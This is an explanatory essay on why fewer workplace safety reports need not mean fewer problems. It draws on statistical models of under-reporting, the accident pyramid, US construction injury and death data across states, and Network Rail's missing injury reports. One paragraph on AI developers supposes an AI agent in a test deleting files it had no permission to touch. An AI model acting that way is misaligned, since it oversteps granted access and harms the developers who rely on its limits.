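# When Fewer Safety Reports Do Not Mean Fewer Problems: Severity, Reporters, Anonymity and Delay as Evidence

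## What a fall in reports can mean and how to tell

Hospitals, railways, nuclear plants and, more recently, AI developers ask their staff to report what goes wrong at work. A safety report briefly describes one event, including what happened, where, how bad it was and, often, who is reporting it. Managers and regulators read the reports to find hazards, and they also count them because counting is easy and the totals fit on a chart. A falling count may mean that less is going wrong, or that as much is going wrong as before and fewer people are reporting it.

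Staff may stop writing reports because they fear punishment, work under a target for fewer incidents, find the form too long, or have learned that nothing happens after they fill it in. Suppression is the general term for a fall in the chance that anyone reports an event, whatever the cause, even if no manager wants fewer reports.

Most reporting systems sort events into severity classes, from death through serious and minor injury down to the near miss. *Quality indicators for ICU*, a set of guidelines for Indian intensive care units, defines a near miss as an unplanned event that does no harm but could have done. An organisation can lower the count that managers watch by reclassifying events, which means recording them in a milder class or under another cause. SHP's *Safety Metrics*, an article in the British trade press for safety managers, identifies misclassified severity and under-reporting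 as the main biases in injury rates.

### Events times reporting probability

Within one severity class, the number of reports equals the number of events times the reporting probability, which is the chance that an event of that severity is reported. A hundred events with a reporting probability of 0.3 give about 30 reports, and so do 30 events if staff report every one.

*Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data* (Brennan, Bannick and colleagues, 2021) sets out the standard statistical model of under-reporting in two steps. First, events occur at random around an average number, λ, following the Poisson distribution, the usual model for independent events at a steady rate. Then each event is reported with probability p. The number of reports also follows a Poisson distribution, with average λp, so it depends only on the product of λ and p. An average of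 100 events reported with probability 0.3 therefore gives the same average number of reports, and the same scatter from year to year, as an average of 30 events reported with probability 1. The scatter can't be used to tell the two cases apart, and any series of counts is consistent with staff reporting every event.

Longer records do not help much. *A marginal moment matching approach for fitting endemic-epidemic models* (2020), which deals with disease surveillance, concludes that analysts generally cannot estimate the reporting probability from a time series of counts alone. If they wrongly assume full reporting, they describe a different epidemic, one with full reporting and the same averages and correlations. Uninformative assumptions do not solve the problem either. *A Bayesian Model of Underreporting for Sexual Assault on College Campuses* (2024) points out that if an analyst starts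 by treating every reporting probability as equally likely and makes a standard uninformative assumption about λ, the expected number of true events is infinite. This happens because the counts never rule out a reporting probability close to zero, which would imply an enormous number of events.

Knowing more about the people who report may not explain a difference in reports. If the night shift files fewer reports than the day shift, it may have fewer accidents, or it may have tired people and no supervisor to hand the form to. According to *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data* (2018), a model of this type cannot show by itself whether such a factor affects the events or the reporting. Brennan and colleagues tested an easier case, in which one variable affected the events and a separate one affected the reporting. They simulated 50 data points 5,000 times.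 However strong they made the effect on reporting, the 95% interval for their estimate still included zero, so they could not tell whether the variable raised or lowered reporting.

Information from outside the reports can help show whether a fall means fewer problems or less reporting. The best kind is an external anchor, a count of events that does not depend on the willingness of staff to report, such as deaths, automatically detected events or events found in an audit of records. The statistical literature calls this validation data. Brennan and colleagues checked the model on injuries by treating hospital in-patient cases as the "reported" ones, holding back the total number of injuries, and comparing the model's answer with that total. An expert's estimate of the reporting probability can replace an anchor, but then much of the answer comes from the expert. Brennan and colleagues cite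 a model of tuberculosis in Brazil that started from World Health Organization estimates, and its developers stressed how strongly the results depended on those estimates.

Many organisations have neither an anchor nor a good estimate, but they do have the reports, each with a severity class, a team, a date and perhaps a name. A signature is a pattern in those details that suppression would tend to produce.

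### One fall and several explanations

Suppose an organisation has 1,000 minor events and 20 severe ones in one year. Staff report half of the minor events and all of the severe ones, so 20 of the 520 reports (3.8%) concern severe events. The next year, staff file 260 reports, a fall that could have several causes.

| What happened in year two | Minor events | Severe events | Minor reports | Severe reports | All reports | Severe share |
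|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Year one, for comparison) | 1,000 | 20 | 500 | 20 | 520 | 3.8% |
| All events halved | 500 | 10 | 250 | 10 | 260 | 3.8% |
| Reporting of minor events fell to 24% | 1,000 | 20 | 240 | 20 | 260 | 7.7% |
| Minor events alone fell | 480 | 20 | 240 | 20 | 260 | 7.7% |
| Reporting of both classes halved | 1,000 | 20 | 250 | 10 | 260 | 3.8% |
| Minor reporting fell to 24%, and staff recorded 10 severe events as minor | 1,000 | 20 | 250 | 10 | 260 | 3.8% |

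If reports fall by half because the place became twice as safe, the severity mix (the share of reports in each severity class) stays the same. If they fall by half only because people stopped reporting minor events, the severe share doubles. So in these two cases, the severity mix distinguishes a real improvement from a drop in reporting.

In the fourth row, staff report exactly as they did in year one and severe events are as common as before, but a real improvement has cut minor events from 1,000 to 480. The reports are identical to those in the third row, so anyone who took the 7.7% as proof of suppression would wrongly accuse an organisation that had prevented 520 minor events.

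The mix of severe and minor reports can also miss suppression, as the last two rows show. If fear stops people from reporting severe and minor events equally, the mix doesn't change. It can also stay the same when suppression is combined with reclassification. Recording ten broken bones as sprains is enough to make a year of suppressed reports look like a year in which all harm fell by half.

The severity ratio is the number of less severe reports for each severe one. It equals the true ratio of minor to severe events, multiplied by how likely minor events are to be reported relative to severe ones. In year one, the true ratio is 50 and minor events are half as likely to be reported, so the severity ratio is 25. A drop from 25 to 12 can come from a change in either factor, just as a drop in report counts can come from a change in either λ or p.

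The table also leaves out exposure, such as hours worked, and the chance variation that affects small counts. The usual American injury rate, the total recordable incident rate (TRIR), adjusts for exposure by counting recordable injuries per 200,000 hours of work, as Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2021) explain in *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*. Chance is harder to remove. In an earlier version of the same study, Hallowell and colleagues (2020) used 17 years of data and found that the occurrence of recordable injuries was almost entirely random. In the example above, a workplace that averages 20 severe events a year would have between about 11 and 29 in most years. With 240 minor reports, the severe share could range from 4.4% to 10.8% without any change in the workplace or in the habits of its staff.

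### The accident pyramid

The severity mix would be far better evidence if the true ratio of minor to severe events were constant. Safety managers believed something close to that for much of the twentieth century. Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, proposed in 1931 that out of every 330 accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause a minor injury and one causes a major injury. These figures are usually drawn as a triangle or pyramid. In the 1960s Frank Bird analysed some 1.75 million accident reports and arrived at a steeper pyramid, with one serious injury for every 10 minor injuries, 30 cases of damage and 600 near misses.

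If the ratio of minor to serious injuries were fixed, underreporting would be easy to estimate. Under Bird's ratio, a site with two serious injuries should have about 20 minor ones. If it reported eight, it would be reporting about 40% of its minor injuries.

In *Reviewing Heinrich*, Manuele (2011) tried to trace the research behind Heinrich's ratio but could not. A co-author of the fifth edition of Heinrich's book had only the earlier editions to work from. In the first edition, all 330 accidents "have the same cause". In the second they are instead of the same kind, and in the third they are of the same kind and happen to the same person. None of these changes is explained. As a counterexample to the ratio, Manuele describes a construction worker who steps backwards into an unguarded opening on the tenth floor and who, by Heinrich's ratio, would have ten chances in eleven of escaping without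 injury.

Even the size of Heinrich's data set is in doubt. The fourth edition of his book, published 28 years after the first, mentions a study of over 5,000 cases, but later accounts describe ten times as many. *Quality indicators for ICU* notes that people came to call the ratio a law, though it was only an estimate.

Users of the pyramid have also misread its top level. Heinrich counted as "major" any injury reported to an insurer or a state compensation commissioner, which in practice covered nearly anything beyond first aid. Manuele describes a safety director who thought his company had confirmed the theory because in one year it had one death and 30 injuries that caused lost working days. Under Heinrich's definition, all 31 were major. Two severity ratios can be compared only if their classes are defined the same way.

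The evidence mostly suggests that the ratios between injuries of different severity are not constant. British figures from the mid-1990s gave 207 major injuries, 1,402 injuries with more than three days off work and 2,754 minor injuries for each death, or about two minor injuries for each one in the over-three-day class. A study of work in confined spaces, where accidents tend to be either fatal or trivial, found only 1.2 minor injuries for each serious injury or death. Some of this variation must come from real differences between kinds of work, but some may come from reporting, because the ratios leave out any minor injury that nobody reported. Since the ratios already depend on an unknown reporting probability, they are a poor way to estimate it.

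Manuele's best evidence is that American workers' compensation claims fell by 54.7% between 1991 and 2008, according to the National Council on Compensation Insurance, and that small claims fell fastest. Between 1999 and 2003, the decline in claims worth $10,000 to $50,000 was about a third of the decline in claims under $2,000; for claims above $50,000 it was about a fifth. Manuele takes this as proof that reducing minor injuries does not reduce serious ones proportionally. If so, it is a national example of the fourth row of the table. But someone has to file each claim, and a worker with a $1,000 injury can more easily decide not to than one with a $60,000 injury. The figures would look the same if small injuries had held steady and workers had claimed for fewer of them, and the claims data can't show which happened.

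*Workplace Accidents and Self-Organized Criticality* (2018) finds that across American job categories, including dangerous ones such as mining, accident frequency falls with severity along a power law, so each doubling of severity divides the frequency by the same factor. The paper treats this as support for Heinrich's idea that small and large accidents have a common origin. That may be right, but readers of safety reports need to know whether one employer's ratio of minor to serious accidents stays fixed from year to year, and a pattern in the pooled accidents of a whole occupation is weak evidence of that.

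Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, used 13 years of records from more than 25,000 American mines. They found that incidents at a mine in one year predicted a death there the next, and that more severe incidents were stronger predictors, which is the pattern the safety triangle describes. However, the pattern depended on how they divided up severity. Hallowell and colleagues found no discernible association between the recordable injury rate and deaths. The two studies do not quite conflict, because Hallowell and colleagues combine all recordable injuries into one rate, while Yorio and Moore separate incidents by severity and follow each mine. Neither finds a constant that applies across workplaces.

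A weaker assumption is still a reasonable default: one organisation's own ratio should not change much while its work stays the same. It fails when the organisation succeeds in preventing minor accidents, which most safety departments are trying to do.

### Four signatures of suppression

When reports fall because people have stopped reporting, the share of severe reports should rise, as it did in the worked example, because severe events are harder to keep quiet. Someone who slips and bruises an elbow can say nothing and leave no trace, but a broken leg brings an ambulance, a sick note and an insurer. *Serious and major incidents*, a page from the Dutch air traffic control organisation LVNL, makes the same assumption. It says the severest incidents tend not to depend on people's attitude to reporting, which is why air traffic organisations around the world commonly use them as an indicator.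 LVNL gives no figures for this and claims only a tendency. The share of severe reports can also rise for an innocent reason, when a campaign succeeds in reducing cuts and slips. Severity ratios were part of the evidence that exposed missing injury reports at Network Rail, the company that runs Britain's railway infrastructure.

Suppression is also rarely even across an organisation. Some managers punish bad news while others thank people for it, and some teams have bonuses that depend on their injury rates. Reports should then keep arriving from places where reporting is safe or is somebody's job, and mostly stop elsewhere. Reporter concentration compares the share of reports that come from a few teams or roles with those groups' share of the relevant work.

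The effective number of reporting teams measures how evenly reports are spread across teams. It is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of each team's share of all reports. Economists use the same sum to measure how concentrated a market is. If five teams each file 20% of the reports, the sum is 5 × 0.04 = 0.2 and the effective number is 5. If one team files 70% and the other four file 7.5% each, the sum is 0.49 + 4 × 0.0056, or about 0.51, and the effective number is about 2. All five teams are still reporting, but the reports are about as concentrated as if two teams had each filed half.

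That drop from five to two has an innocent explanation if dangerous work has shifted to the busy team. A team that now does 70% of the hazardous hours should be expected to file 70% of the reports, so the measure has to include each team's share of those hours. Chance can also lower the number of effective teams. Ten reports spread at random over five equally active teams would give an average sum of squares of 0.28, which corresponds to about 3.6 effective teams, even with no suppression.

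Anonymity is harder to interpret. The anonymous share is anonymous reports divided by all reports, so it can stay the same while the number of anonymous reports falls sharply. If 52 of 520 reports are anonymous in one year and 26 of 260 in the next, the number has halved but the share is 10% both times. Suppression could lower the share if people who would only report anonymously, and who presumably have the most to lose, stop reporting once they suspect that someone can trace them. The share could also fall because staff have come to feel safe enough to sign their reports. Fear can instead raise the share by driving people who used to sign into the anonymous channel. Company hotline records are relevant to whether fear lowers the share or raises it.

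Reporting delay is the time from an event to the report of it, not to its discovery or its disclosure outside the organisation. People who expect trouble for reporting tend to hesitate. They ask a colleague first, or wait until their appraisal is over or they have moved to another team. Some never report at all, so longer delays among the reports that do arrive may mean that more events are going unreported. But the average delay also rises when people begin to trust a reporting channel and use it to report old events. Delay is also easy to mismeasure. For example, delays always look short for the most recent months because the late reports have not yet come in.

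Waiting for late reports does not account for events that are never reported. *Multivariate Hierarchical Frameworks for Modelling Delayed Reporting in Count Data* (2019) distinguishes the reports received so far for a given period, the total that will eventually arrive, and the true number of events. The eventual total can still be well below the true number. Without some observation of the true count or an informed estimate of the reporting rate, the paper's model cannot separate a low event rate from a low reporting rate.

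The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees civil nuclear power in the United States, already recommends watching patterns like these. Its *Guidance for Establishing and Maintaining a Safety Conscious Work Environment* (2005) suggests several indicators of whether plant staff feel free to speak up. One is the percentage of anonymous concerns, which the NRC treats as a possible sign of how willing employees are to raise concerns without fear. The guidance is voluntary and draws on inspections of troubled sites, reviews of good programmes and conversations with people in the industry, so it reflects professional judgement and doesn't measure how accurate the indicators are. It warns that "[n]o single indicator is sufficient in itself to identify weaknesses" and recommends following trends in several.

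Several signatures of underreporting are much stronger evidence than one when it is hard to think of a single ordinary event that would produce them all. If a company closes a site where people did routine, mildly dangerous work, minor events drop, so the severe share rises, and the remaining reports come from fewer teams. Two signatures then appear together even though nobody is withholding reports. By contrast, a campaign against minor injuries can explain a change in the severity mix, but not why one team, with the same work and hours as before, has filed nothing since March.

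Two other comparisons on the NRC's list use some evidence from outside the organisation's own reports. Plants can compare the number of concerns that staff raise internally with the number of allegations that reach the NRC. If internal concerns fall while allegations rise, staff probably still have concerns. Allegations are only a partial check, though, because someone must still be willing to make them. Plants can also look at the share of their significant problems that came to light through a failure or an outside inspection. An inspector can find a fault without a member of staff coming forward, although somebody has to have sent the inspector to the right place.

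## Construction injuries and deaths compared across US states

An employer can easily leave a sprained back out of its injury log, but a death on a building site is much harder to hide, so deaths are a natural outside check on injury reports. Mendeloff and Burns (2013), in *States with low non-fatal injury rates have high fatality rates and vice-versa*, compared construction injuries and deaths across American states. States with lower reported injury rates tended to have higher death rates.

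The Bureau of Labor Statistics, a federal agency, collects both the injury and death figures. Its Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses collects records from a sample of employers. Mendeloff and Burns used the survey's rate of DART cases, which are injuries serious enough to cause days away from work, restricted work or a job transfer. They took deaths from a separate count, the Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries. They averaged each state's rates over 2003 to 2005 and again over 2006 to 2008, then calculated the correlation between the injury and death rates. A correlation ranges from +1, when two rates rise in perfect step, to −1, when one falls exactly as the other rises.

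If states' injury and death rates both reflected how dangerous the work was, and employers everywhere reported in the same way, the correlation between the rates should be positive. It was between −0.30 and −0.70 for construction as a whole and for special trade contractors, such as roofers and electricians. Adjusting for each state's mix of construction work changed little. Other researchers had doubted that the two rates must rise together, but according to Mendeloff and Burns, none had suggested that they would move in opposite directions.

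RAND's *States with Low Workplace Nonfatal Injury Rates Have High Fatality Rates* (2012), a press release from the research organisation where Mendeloff worked, lists two groups of states. Arizona, California, Maine, Oregon, Washington and Wisconsin had high rates of reported injuries and low death rates. Alabama, Arkansas, Georgia, Kentucky, Louisiana and Tennessee had low rates of reported injuries and high death rates.

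Mendeloff and Gray (2020), in *Measuring Workplace Risks across States*, repeated the comparison for 24 states over 1996 to 2014. They dropped states that had not paid for a larger survey sample, or that had too few workers or cases. They also excluded deaths from highway crashes, public transport accidents and violence, to focus on the hazards of construction itself. Those causes account for 25% to 30% of construction deaths but only about 5% of DART cases.

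The correlation was −0.37 over the whole period, and −0.45 and −0.44 in its two halves. With only 24 states, a correlation of −0.37 has a 95% interval from about −0.67 to just above zero, so it is weak evidence by itself. The similar results in the two halves make it unlikely that a few unusual years produced the correlation, but they add only limited support because both halves cover the same states. *Work-related injuries and illnesses and their association with hour of work* reports that Oregon, one of the heavy reporters, still had a rate of non-fatal construction injuries and illnesses 1.6 times the national rate in 2017.

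Politicians have already misread the injury rates. In 1999, opponents of a bill to make firms set up safety programmes pointed out that California, Washington and Oregon already required them and had more lost-workday injuries than the national average. Mendeloff and Gray note that all three states had death rates well below average.

### Deaths as an external anchor

The death census is valuable because the Bureau compiles it from many sources. Mendeloff and Staetsky (2014), in *Occupational Fatality Risks in the United States and the United Kingdom*, put the number at about 20, including death certificates, workers' compensation records, news reports and the files of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator. If an employer does not report a death, the census would miss it only if all the other sources did too. Morantz, in *Has Devolution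 Injured American Workers?*, a study of construction safety enforcement, cites a finding that an older count based only on death certificates contained about 15% fewer deaths.

The census still misses some deaths, and the Bureau names farms, the sea and highways as places where this is likely. Morantz found that states with more construction workers who spoke little or no English had fewer recorded deaths, although OSHA's own studies suggested that such workers were, if anything, more likely to die on the job. She suspects that the census may miss deaths among foreign-born workers, especially those working illegally. If it misses them more often in some states than in others, comparisons between states will be skewed. Even so, deaths are a better measure than injuries, and researchers now often prefer them. CPWR's *Key Findings from Research* (2022), a summary from an American construction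 research centre, gives two reasons for using deaths to compare states: the records are more complete, and they rank the states quite differently.

### Why states with fewer reported injuries have more deaths

Mendeloff and Gray think that employers in some states are more likely to suppress injury reports, and that these employers are often less committed to safety. The same attitude would then explain both the low number of reported injuries and the deaths. That is plausible, but the states also differ in other ways. RAND describes the states with few reported injuries as mostly southern, with lower wages, weaker unions and lower compensation benefits for injured workers. States with many reported injuries tended to be in the West, with higher pay and benefits, stronger unions and more workplace inspections.

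Compensation has the clearest link to reporting. Injured workers must wait three days for wage-replacement benefits in some states and seven in others. Someone who needs five days to recover can collect benefits only under the three-day rule, so workers in seven-day states have less reason to report such an injury or stay home. Mendeloff and Gray cite reported non-fatal injury rates 30% to 40% lower in the seven-day states.

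Morantz's statistical models use injury records from 1987 to 1998 and deaths from 1992 to 1998. They adjust for several features of each state and, for injuries only, the type of construction. Each extra day of waiting was associated with about 7% fewer reported injuries involving lost or restricted work, and about 5% more deaths outside vehicle accidents. Compounded over the four days between a three-day and a seven-day rule, that is roughly 24% fewer reported injuries and 24% more deaths. The maximum weekly payment made no clear difference to reported injuries, so workers seem to care more about how soon payments start than how large they are.

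The reason a long wait would reduce reports is clearer than the reason it would increase deaths. RAND suggests that generous benefits raise insurance premiums, which gives employers a reason to prevent injuries. Mendeloff and Gray add that when there are fewer claims, employers, workers and regulators know less about the dangers of a site. Morantz suggests that workers who do not seek treatment for minor injuries may be at greater risk of fatal ones.

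The waiting period may also reflect other features of these states. Mendeloff and Gray, in *Explaining State-Level Variations in Construction Fatality Rates*, a 2018 conference abstract covering 32 states, say it "is clearly capturing other features" that need more study. Gray and Mendeloff (2023), in *Preventing construction deaths*, again found substantially higher death rates in states with longer waiting periods, using data from 1992 to 2016. States rarely changed their rules in those years, so Gray and Mendeloff call their results suggestive and do not claim to have shown a cause.

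In Morantz's models, states with more unionised construction workers had fewer deaths but no fewer reported injuries. This could happen if unions prevented injuries but also made their members more willing to report them, or if unions had no effect on minor injuries.

Differences in enforcement could explain the pattern without any underreporting. In 21 states, state officials enforce workplace safety rules in private firms, and OSHA does so elsewhere. Morantz found about 7% to 15% more lost-work injuries in the states that run their own enforcement, but about 14% to 18% fewer deaths outside vehicle accidents. Federal inspectors cite more violations and collect larger fines, which may lead firms to hide injuries. But Morantz considers it equally possible that strict enforcement works better against routine injuries, while the states' lighter fines and repeated inspections do more to prevent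 deaths. The states on RAND's lists fit this only loosely. Four of the six heavy reporters run their own enforcement, but so do Kentucky and Tennessee, at the other end.

Deaths and injuries have different causes. Morantz cites figures in which falls cause more than a third of deaths but 22% of non-fatal injuries, while exposure to harmful substances causes a seventh of deaths but only 3% of injuries. Mendeloff and Gray reply that if deaths and injuries were simply unrelated, the correlation between them would be near zero, not clearly negative. This answers the objection that the two are unrelated, but not Morantz's objection that preventing one kind of accident comes at the expense of preventing the other.

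The best clue comes from Mendeloff and Burns, who found a much smaller negative correlation when they compared only fatal and non-fatal falls from heights. This could favour the explanation that fatal and non-fatal injuries usually have different causes, since the correlation shrinks when the cause is the same. It could also favour under-reporting, since people who survive a fall from a height are often too badly hurt for anyone to hide the injury. Comparing only falls can't separate the two explanations, because it changes both the cause and the severity of the injuries being compared.

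The journal also published a commentary on the paper, *An inverse relationship between injuries and fatalities: What is surprising—and what is not*, by Lessin and McQuiston, two staff members of the United Steelworkers trade union. Much of the literature it cites concerns pressure on workers not to report, including government audits of employers' injury records and safety bonus schemes, and a study of reporting among union carpenters. RAND quotes Mendeloff as surprised by the result, but people who had read that literature had less reason to be surprised.

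### Finland and other countries

Finland is an important test because its records should be hard to suppress. Saloniemi and Oksanen (1998), in *Accidents and Fatal Accidents*, followed Finnish construction and manufacturing from 1977 to 1991. Fatal and non-fatal accidents moved in opposite directions, and the relationship was statistically significant in construction. Saloniemi and Oksanen took this as support for the idea that different kinds of accident have different causes, but warned that the way officials produce accident statistics also affects the non-fatal figures.

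In Construction Industry RT's *In a coffee table discussion, Janne Sysi-Aho explains why statistics lie* (2024), an analyst at Finland's workers' compensation centre says the country's insurance system records all occupational accidents, which is rare internationally. If the records were as complete in the 1980s, under-reporting can't explain much of the Finnish result, and the case for different causes in America looks stronger too. But the Finnish study followed one country over time, and its construction death rate rose when there was less building, so something in the building cycle could have produced the pattern without any lasting difference between places.

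Comparisons between countries are less reliable. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2009) warned against comparing the American and Swedish figures, which count reported injuries, with those of Canada, Finland and France, which count insurance claims. For this reason, Mendeloff and Staetsky compared only deaths. They found that the British death rate was about a third of the American rate in 2010.

Lim, Yoon and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship between Free Press and Under-Reporting of Non-Fatal Occupational Injuries*, compared 2015 figures from 39 countries, many of them European, and found no correlation between the fatal and total injury rates. They then calculated each country's lethality rate, the number of deaths per 10,000 recorded injuries, which is the inverse of the severity ratio. It ranged from 5.3 in the United Kingdom to 1,565 in Kyrgyzstan, where almost one recorded injury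 in six was a death. After they adjusted for national income, health spending, the type of data source and several features of the workforce, only press freedom was still clearly associated with lethality. Countries with a less free press had more deaths per recorded injury, which Lim and colleagues interpreted as a sign of hidden non-fatal injuries.

Kyrgyzstan's figure is hard to believe as a description of its workplaces, so here the ratio is a useful warning of poor reporting. But a good ratio does not prove that reporting is good. Britain had the best-looking ratio, yet Mendeloff and Staetsky report that, judging by a national household survey, British employers have failed to report between 40% and 60% of the non-fatal cases they were supposed to report. Lim and colleagues class the British figures they used as insurance records, so the two counts may not be the same.

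### How much is missing

Mendeloff and Gray report that Georgia's construction employers had half the DART rate of Wisconsin's but 2.5 times the death rate. Georgia therefore had a fifth as many reported injuries per death. As with any severity ratio, this gap combines a difference in reporting with a difference in the true ratio of injuries to deaths, and estimates of how much each contributes vary widely with the assumptions used.

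| Assumption | Georgia's reporting probability, relative to Wisconsin's | Georgia's true injury rate, relative to Wisconsin's |
|---|---|---|
| Both states have the same true ratio of injuries to deaths | One fifth | 2.5 times |
| Both states have the same true injury rate | One half | The same |
| Employers in both states report equally | The same | One half |

The bottom row implies that builders in Georgia are hurt half as often as those in Wisconsin but die far more often. That seems unlikely, but given Morantz's argument about enforcement, these figures can't rule it out. Every row is also relative to Wisconsin, whose own reporting probability is unknown. If Wisconsin's employers report 60% of their injuries, the top row means that Georgia's report 12%.

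The ratio of injuries to deaths can also differ widely between states when no employer is involved. *State-Level Estimates of Nonfatal Firearm Injury Hospitalizations, 2000-2021* (2025) finds a strong correlation (0.86) between states' rates of firearm homicide and of hospital stays for non-fatal gunshot wounds. Yet the number of hospital stays per homicide, 2.4 nationally, varied more than fourfold between states. So a fivefold gap between two states is a good reason to audit Georgia's injury logs, but a poor estimate of what an audit would find.

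An AI developer has no equivalent of the death census. A death means the same thing in every state and leaves records with doctors, insurers and officials who do not work for the employer. If an AI agent in an internal test deletes files it had no permission to touch, the only trace is usually in the developer's own logs. Someone at the developer has to find the incident, decide how serious it was and be willing to write it down. Counts of severe incidents therefore depend on staff just as counts of minor ones do, so neither gives a reliable baseline for a ratio between them.

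Some AI incidents harm outsiders, who can report them independently, but only if they notice the harm and can trace it to the developer. An analyst would also have very little data for comparing AI companies. American construction has about 1,000 deaths a year, according to CPWR, yet the correlation across 24 states was still uncertain. For AI, there would be only a handful of companies, each with a few severe incidents that it had classified itself.

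## Network Rail's missing injury reports, 2005 to 2010

Death figures can reveal missing injury reports across a whole country, but a single employer rarely has enough deaths for this to work. At Britain's Network Rail, one employee and two contract workers died in 2009/10. Its regulator instead became suspicious because of the ratio between two classes of injury in the company's own records. The main account of what followed is the *Independent review of RIDDOR reporting by Network Rail and its contractors* (2011) by RSSB, the rail industry's safety body. Network Rail's chairman commissioned the review after pressure from the Unite trade union.

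The RIDDOR regulations of 1995 required British employers to report certain injuries to the authorities. A major injury was one that appeared on a fixed list, including most fractures, amputations and dislocations of large joints, or that kept the person in hospital for more than 24 hours. An over-three-day injury, called a lost-time injury on the railway, left a worker unable to do the full range of normal duties for more than three days in a row. The three days excluded the day of the accident but included weekends, holidays and days spent at work on lighter duties. Network Rail also recorded minor injuries, which fell below both thresholds and which it did not have to report.

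The accident frequency rate was the number of deaths, major injuries and lost-time injuries per 100,000 hours worked over the previous 12 months. Network Rail set targets for this rate from 2004 and lowered them each year. A lost-time injury raised the rate as much as a death. Lost-time injuries were also the most common and least conspicuous of the three, so leaving them out was the easiest way to lower the rate.

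In April 2010 the Office of Rail Regulation (ORR) told Network Rail that it was worried about the small number of lost-time injuries. The company had reported about one for each major injury in 2009/10, but the expected number, based on the accident pyramid, was at least two. ORR had mentioned the falling ratio in its papers for each of the two previous years, but had not asked the company to act on it.

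### Lost-time injuries for each major injury

Network Rail's Maintenance function mostly used its own staff, while Infrastructure Projects, which renewed and upgraded the railway, mostly used contractors. The table gives the number of lost-time injuries per major injury in each. These figures include corrections Network Rail made in 2010, so they are somewhat higher than those ORR first saw.

| Year, April to March | Maintenance | Infrastructure Projects | Other functions | All Network Rail | British construction | Extraction and utilities |
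|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005/06 | 3.3 | 1.2 | 5.3 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| 2006/07 | 3.6 | 1.3 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 3.5 |
| 2007/08 | 2.9 | 0.7 | 3.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| 2008/09 | 2.3 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 3.4 |
| 2009/10 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 5.0 | 1.5 | – | – |
| Part of 2010/11, after a new briefing | 2.9 | 2.5 | – | 2.7 | – | – |

The ratio in maintenance fell by more than half, while the ratios in the two comparison industries hardly changed. Chance does not explain the fall. Maintenance had 40 to 60 major injuries a year, and with 50 major injuries, a ratio of 1.5 has a 95% interval of about 1.0 to 2.2, well below the ratio maintenance started with.

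The ratio is less reliable for smaller groups. The other functions together had only about ten major injuries a year, and their ratio went from 5.3 to 2.4 and back to 5.0 without anyone suspecting a problem. London Underground's track and signalling staff had ratios of 31, 5 and 6 in three successive years, and the 31 probably reflects a year with very few major injuries. An individual contractor has only one or two reportable accidents a year, which is too few for a usable ratio.

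Infrastructure Projects is harder to judge than Maintenance because it has no year of reliable reporting to compare with. Its ratio was already 1.2 in 2005/06, so if contractors were leaving injuries out, they had started before the record begins. The only evidence of what its ratio should have been comes from other industries and from what happened after the briefing.

### The class that carried the target

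The uncorrected records entered by Network Rail staff show where reports went missing. RSSB gives separate ratios of lost-time and minor injuries to major injuries at the start and end of the five years, and the remaining figures are calculated from these ratios.

| For each major injury | Start of 2005/06 | End of 2009/10 |
|---|---|---|
| Lost-time injuries | 3 | 1 |
| Minor injuries | 14 | 18 |
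| All injuries, including the major one | 18 | 20 |
| Major injuries as a share of reportable injuries | 25% | 50% |
| Major injuries as a share of all injuries | 5.6% | 5.0% |

The share of major injuries doubled among the reportable classes, as it should when reports are suppressed, but fell slightly among all injuries. An analyst who looked only at the overall share might have concluded that staff were reporting small injuries a little better than before. That share didn't reveal the problem because people kept reporting bruises and cuts. The missing reports were in the middle severity class, which counted towards the target and was easy to leave out.

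Some of the missing lost-time injuries may have been recorded as minor ones. The number of lost-time injuries reported per major injury fell by two while the number of minor injuries rose by four, more than enough to account for the missing reports. Maintenance units also had an incentive to record injuries this way. From October 2007 the function ranked its 40 local units in a safety league table, and in 2008/09 a unit lost 50 points for an over-three-day injury but gained five for reporting an accident that caused no lost working time. If an injured worker came in the next day and did light work, a manager who misread the rule, deliberately or not, could turn a loss of 50 points into a gain of five.

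Reclassification also affected major injuries, though less. When Network Rail rechecked its records, it found 75 more major injuries than it had published over the five years, or 14% of the corrected total. Of the 49 among its own staff, 12 had never been reported to ORR and 11 had been reported as lost-time injuries. Each of those 11 would have raised the ratio of lost-time to major injuries and made reporting look more complete than it was. Major injuries at Network Rail were therefore a less reliable external check on reporting than deaths are, because they passed through the same forms and managers as lost-time injuries.

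### What happened after the new briefing

In about July 2010, Network Rail briefed its staff and contractors again on what they had to report, and started checking accident reports more closely. This was a rough test of whether better equipment and safer habits had cut lost-time injuries. If they had, the number of reported injuries should have changed little after the briefing, because a briefing does not make track work more dangerous.

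Over the same six four-week periods in each year, staff recorded 835 injuries below the major class in 2009/10 and 801 in 2010/11. Lost-time injuries among these rose from 32 to 82. That rise is far too large to be due to chance, and it brought the company's ratio of lost-time to major injuries back to 2.7.

The total fell from 835 to 801, when it should have risen if the briefing had persuaded people to report injuries they would previously have kept quiet about. The pattern is clearest for slips, trips and falls. Staff recorded 243 in the first year and 247 in the second, but the number classed as lost-time rose from 9 to 34. It looks as though staff had been recording most of these injuries all along, and managers now put them in the right class. The briefing may have done much less about injuries that nobody had written down, in which case a ratio of 2.7 is still too low. RSSB adds a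 similar caveat, that this ratio came before the changes in culture it thought the company needed.

The rebound also varied a great deal between the company's five territories.

| Territory | Lost-time injuries, 2009/10 | Lost-time injuries, 2010/11 | Share of lesser injuries, 2009/10 | Share of lesser injuries, 2010/11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London North West | 4 | 29 | 2.6% | 17.5% |
| Scotland | 4 | 12 | 3.8% | 13.3% |
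| South East | 6 | 17 | 2.5% | 6.6% |
| London North Eastern | 10 | 14 | 4.5% | 6.9% |
| Western | 8 | 10 | 7.0% | 11.8% |

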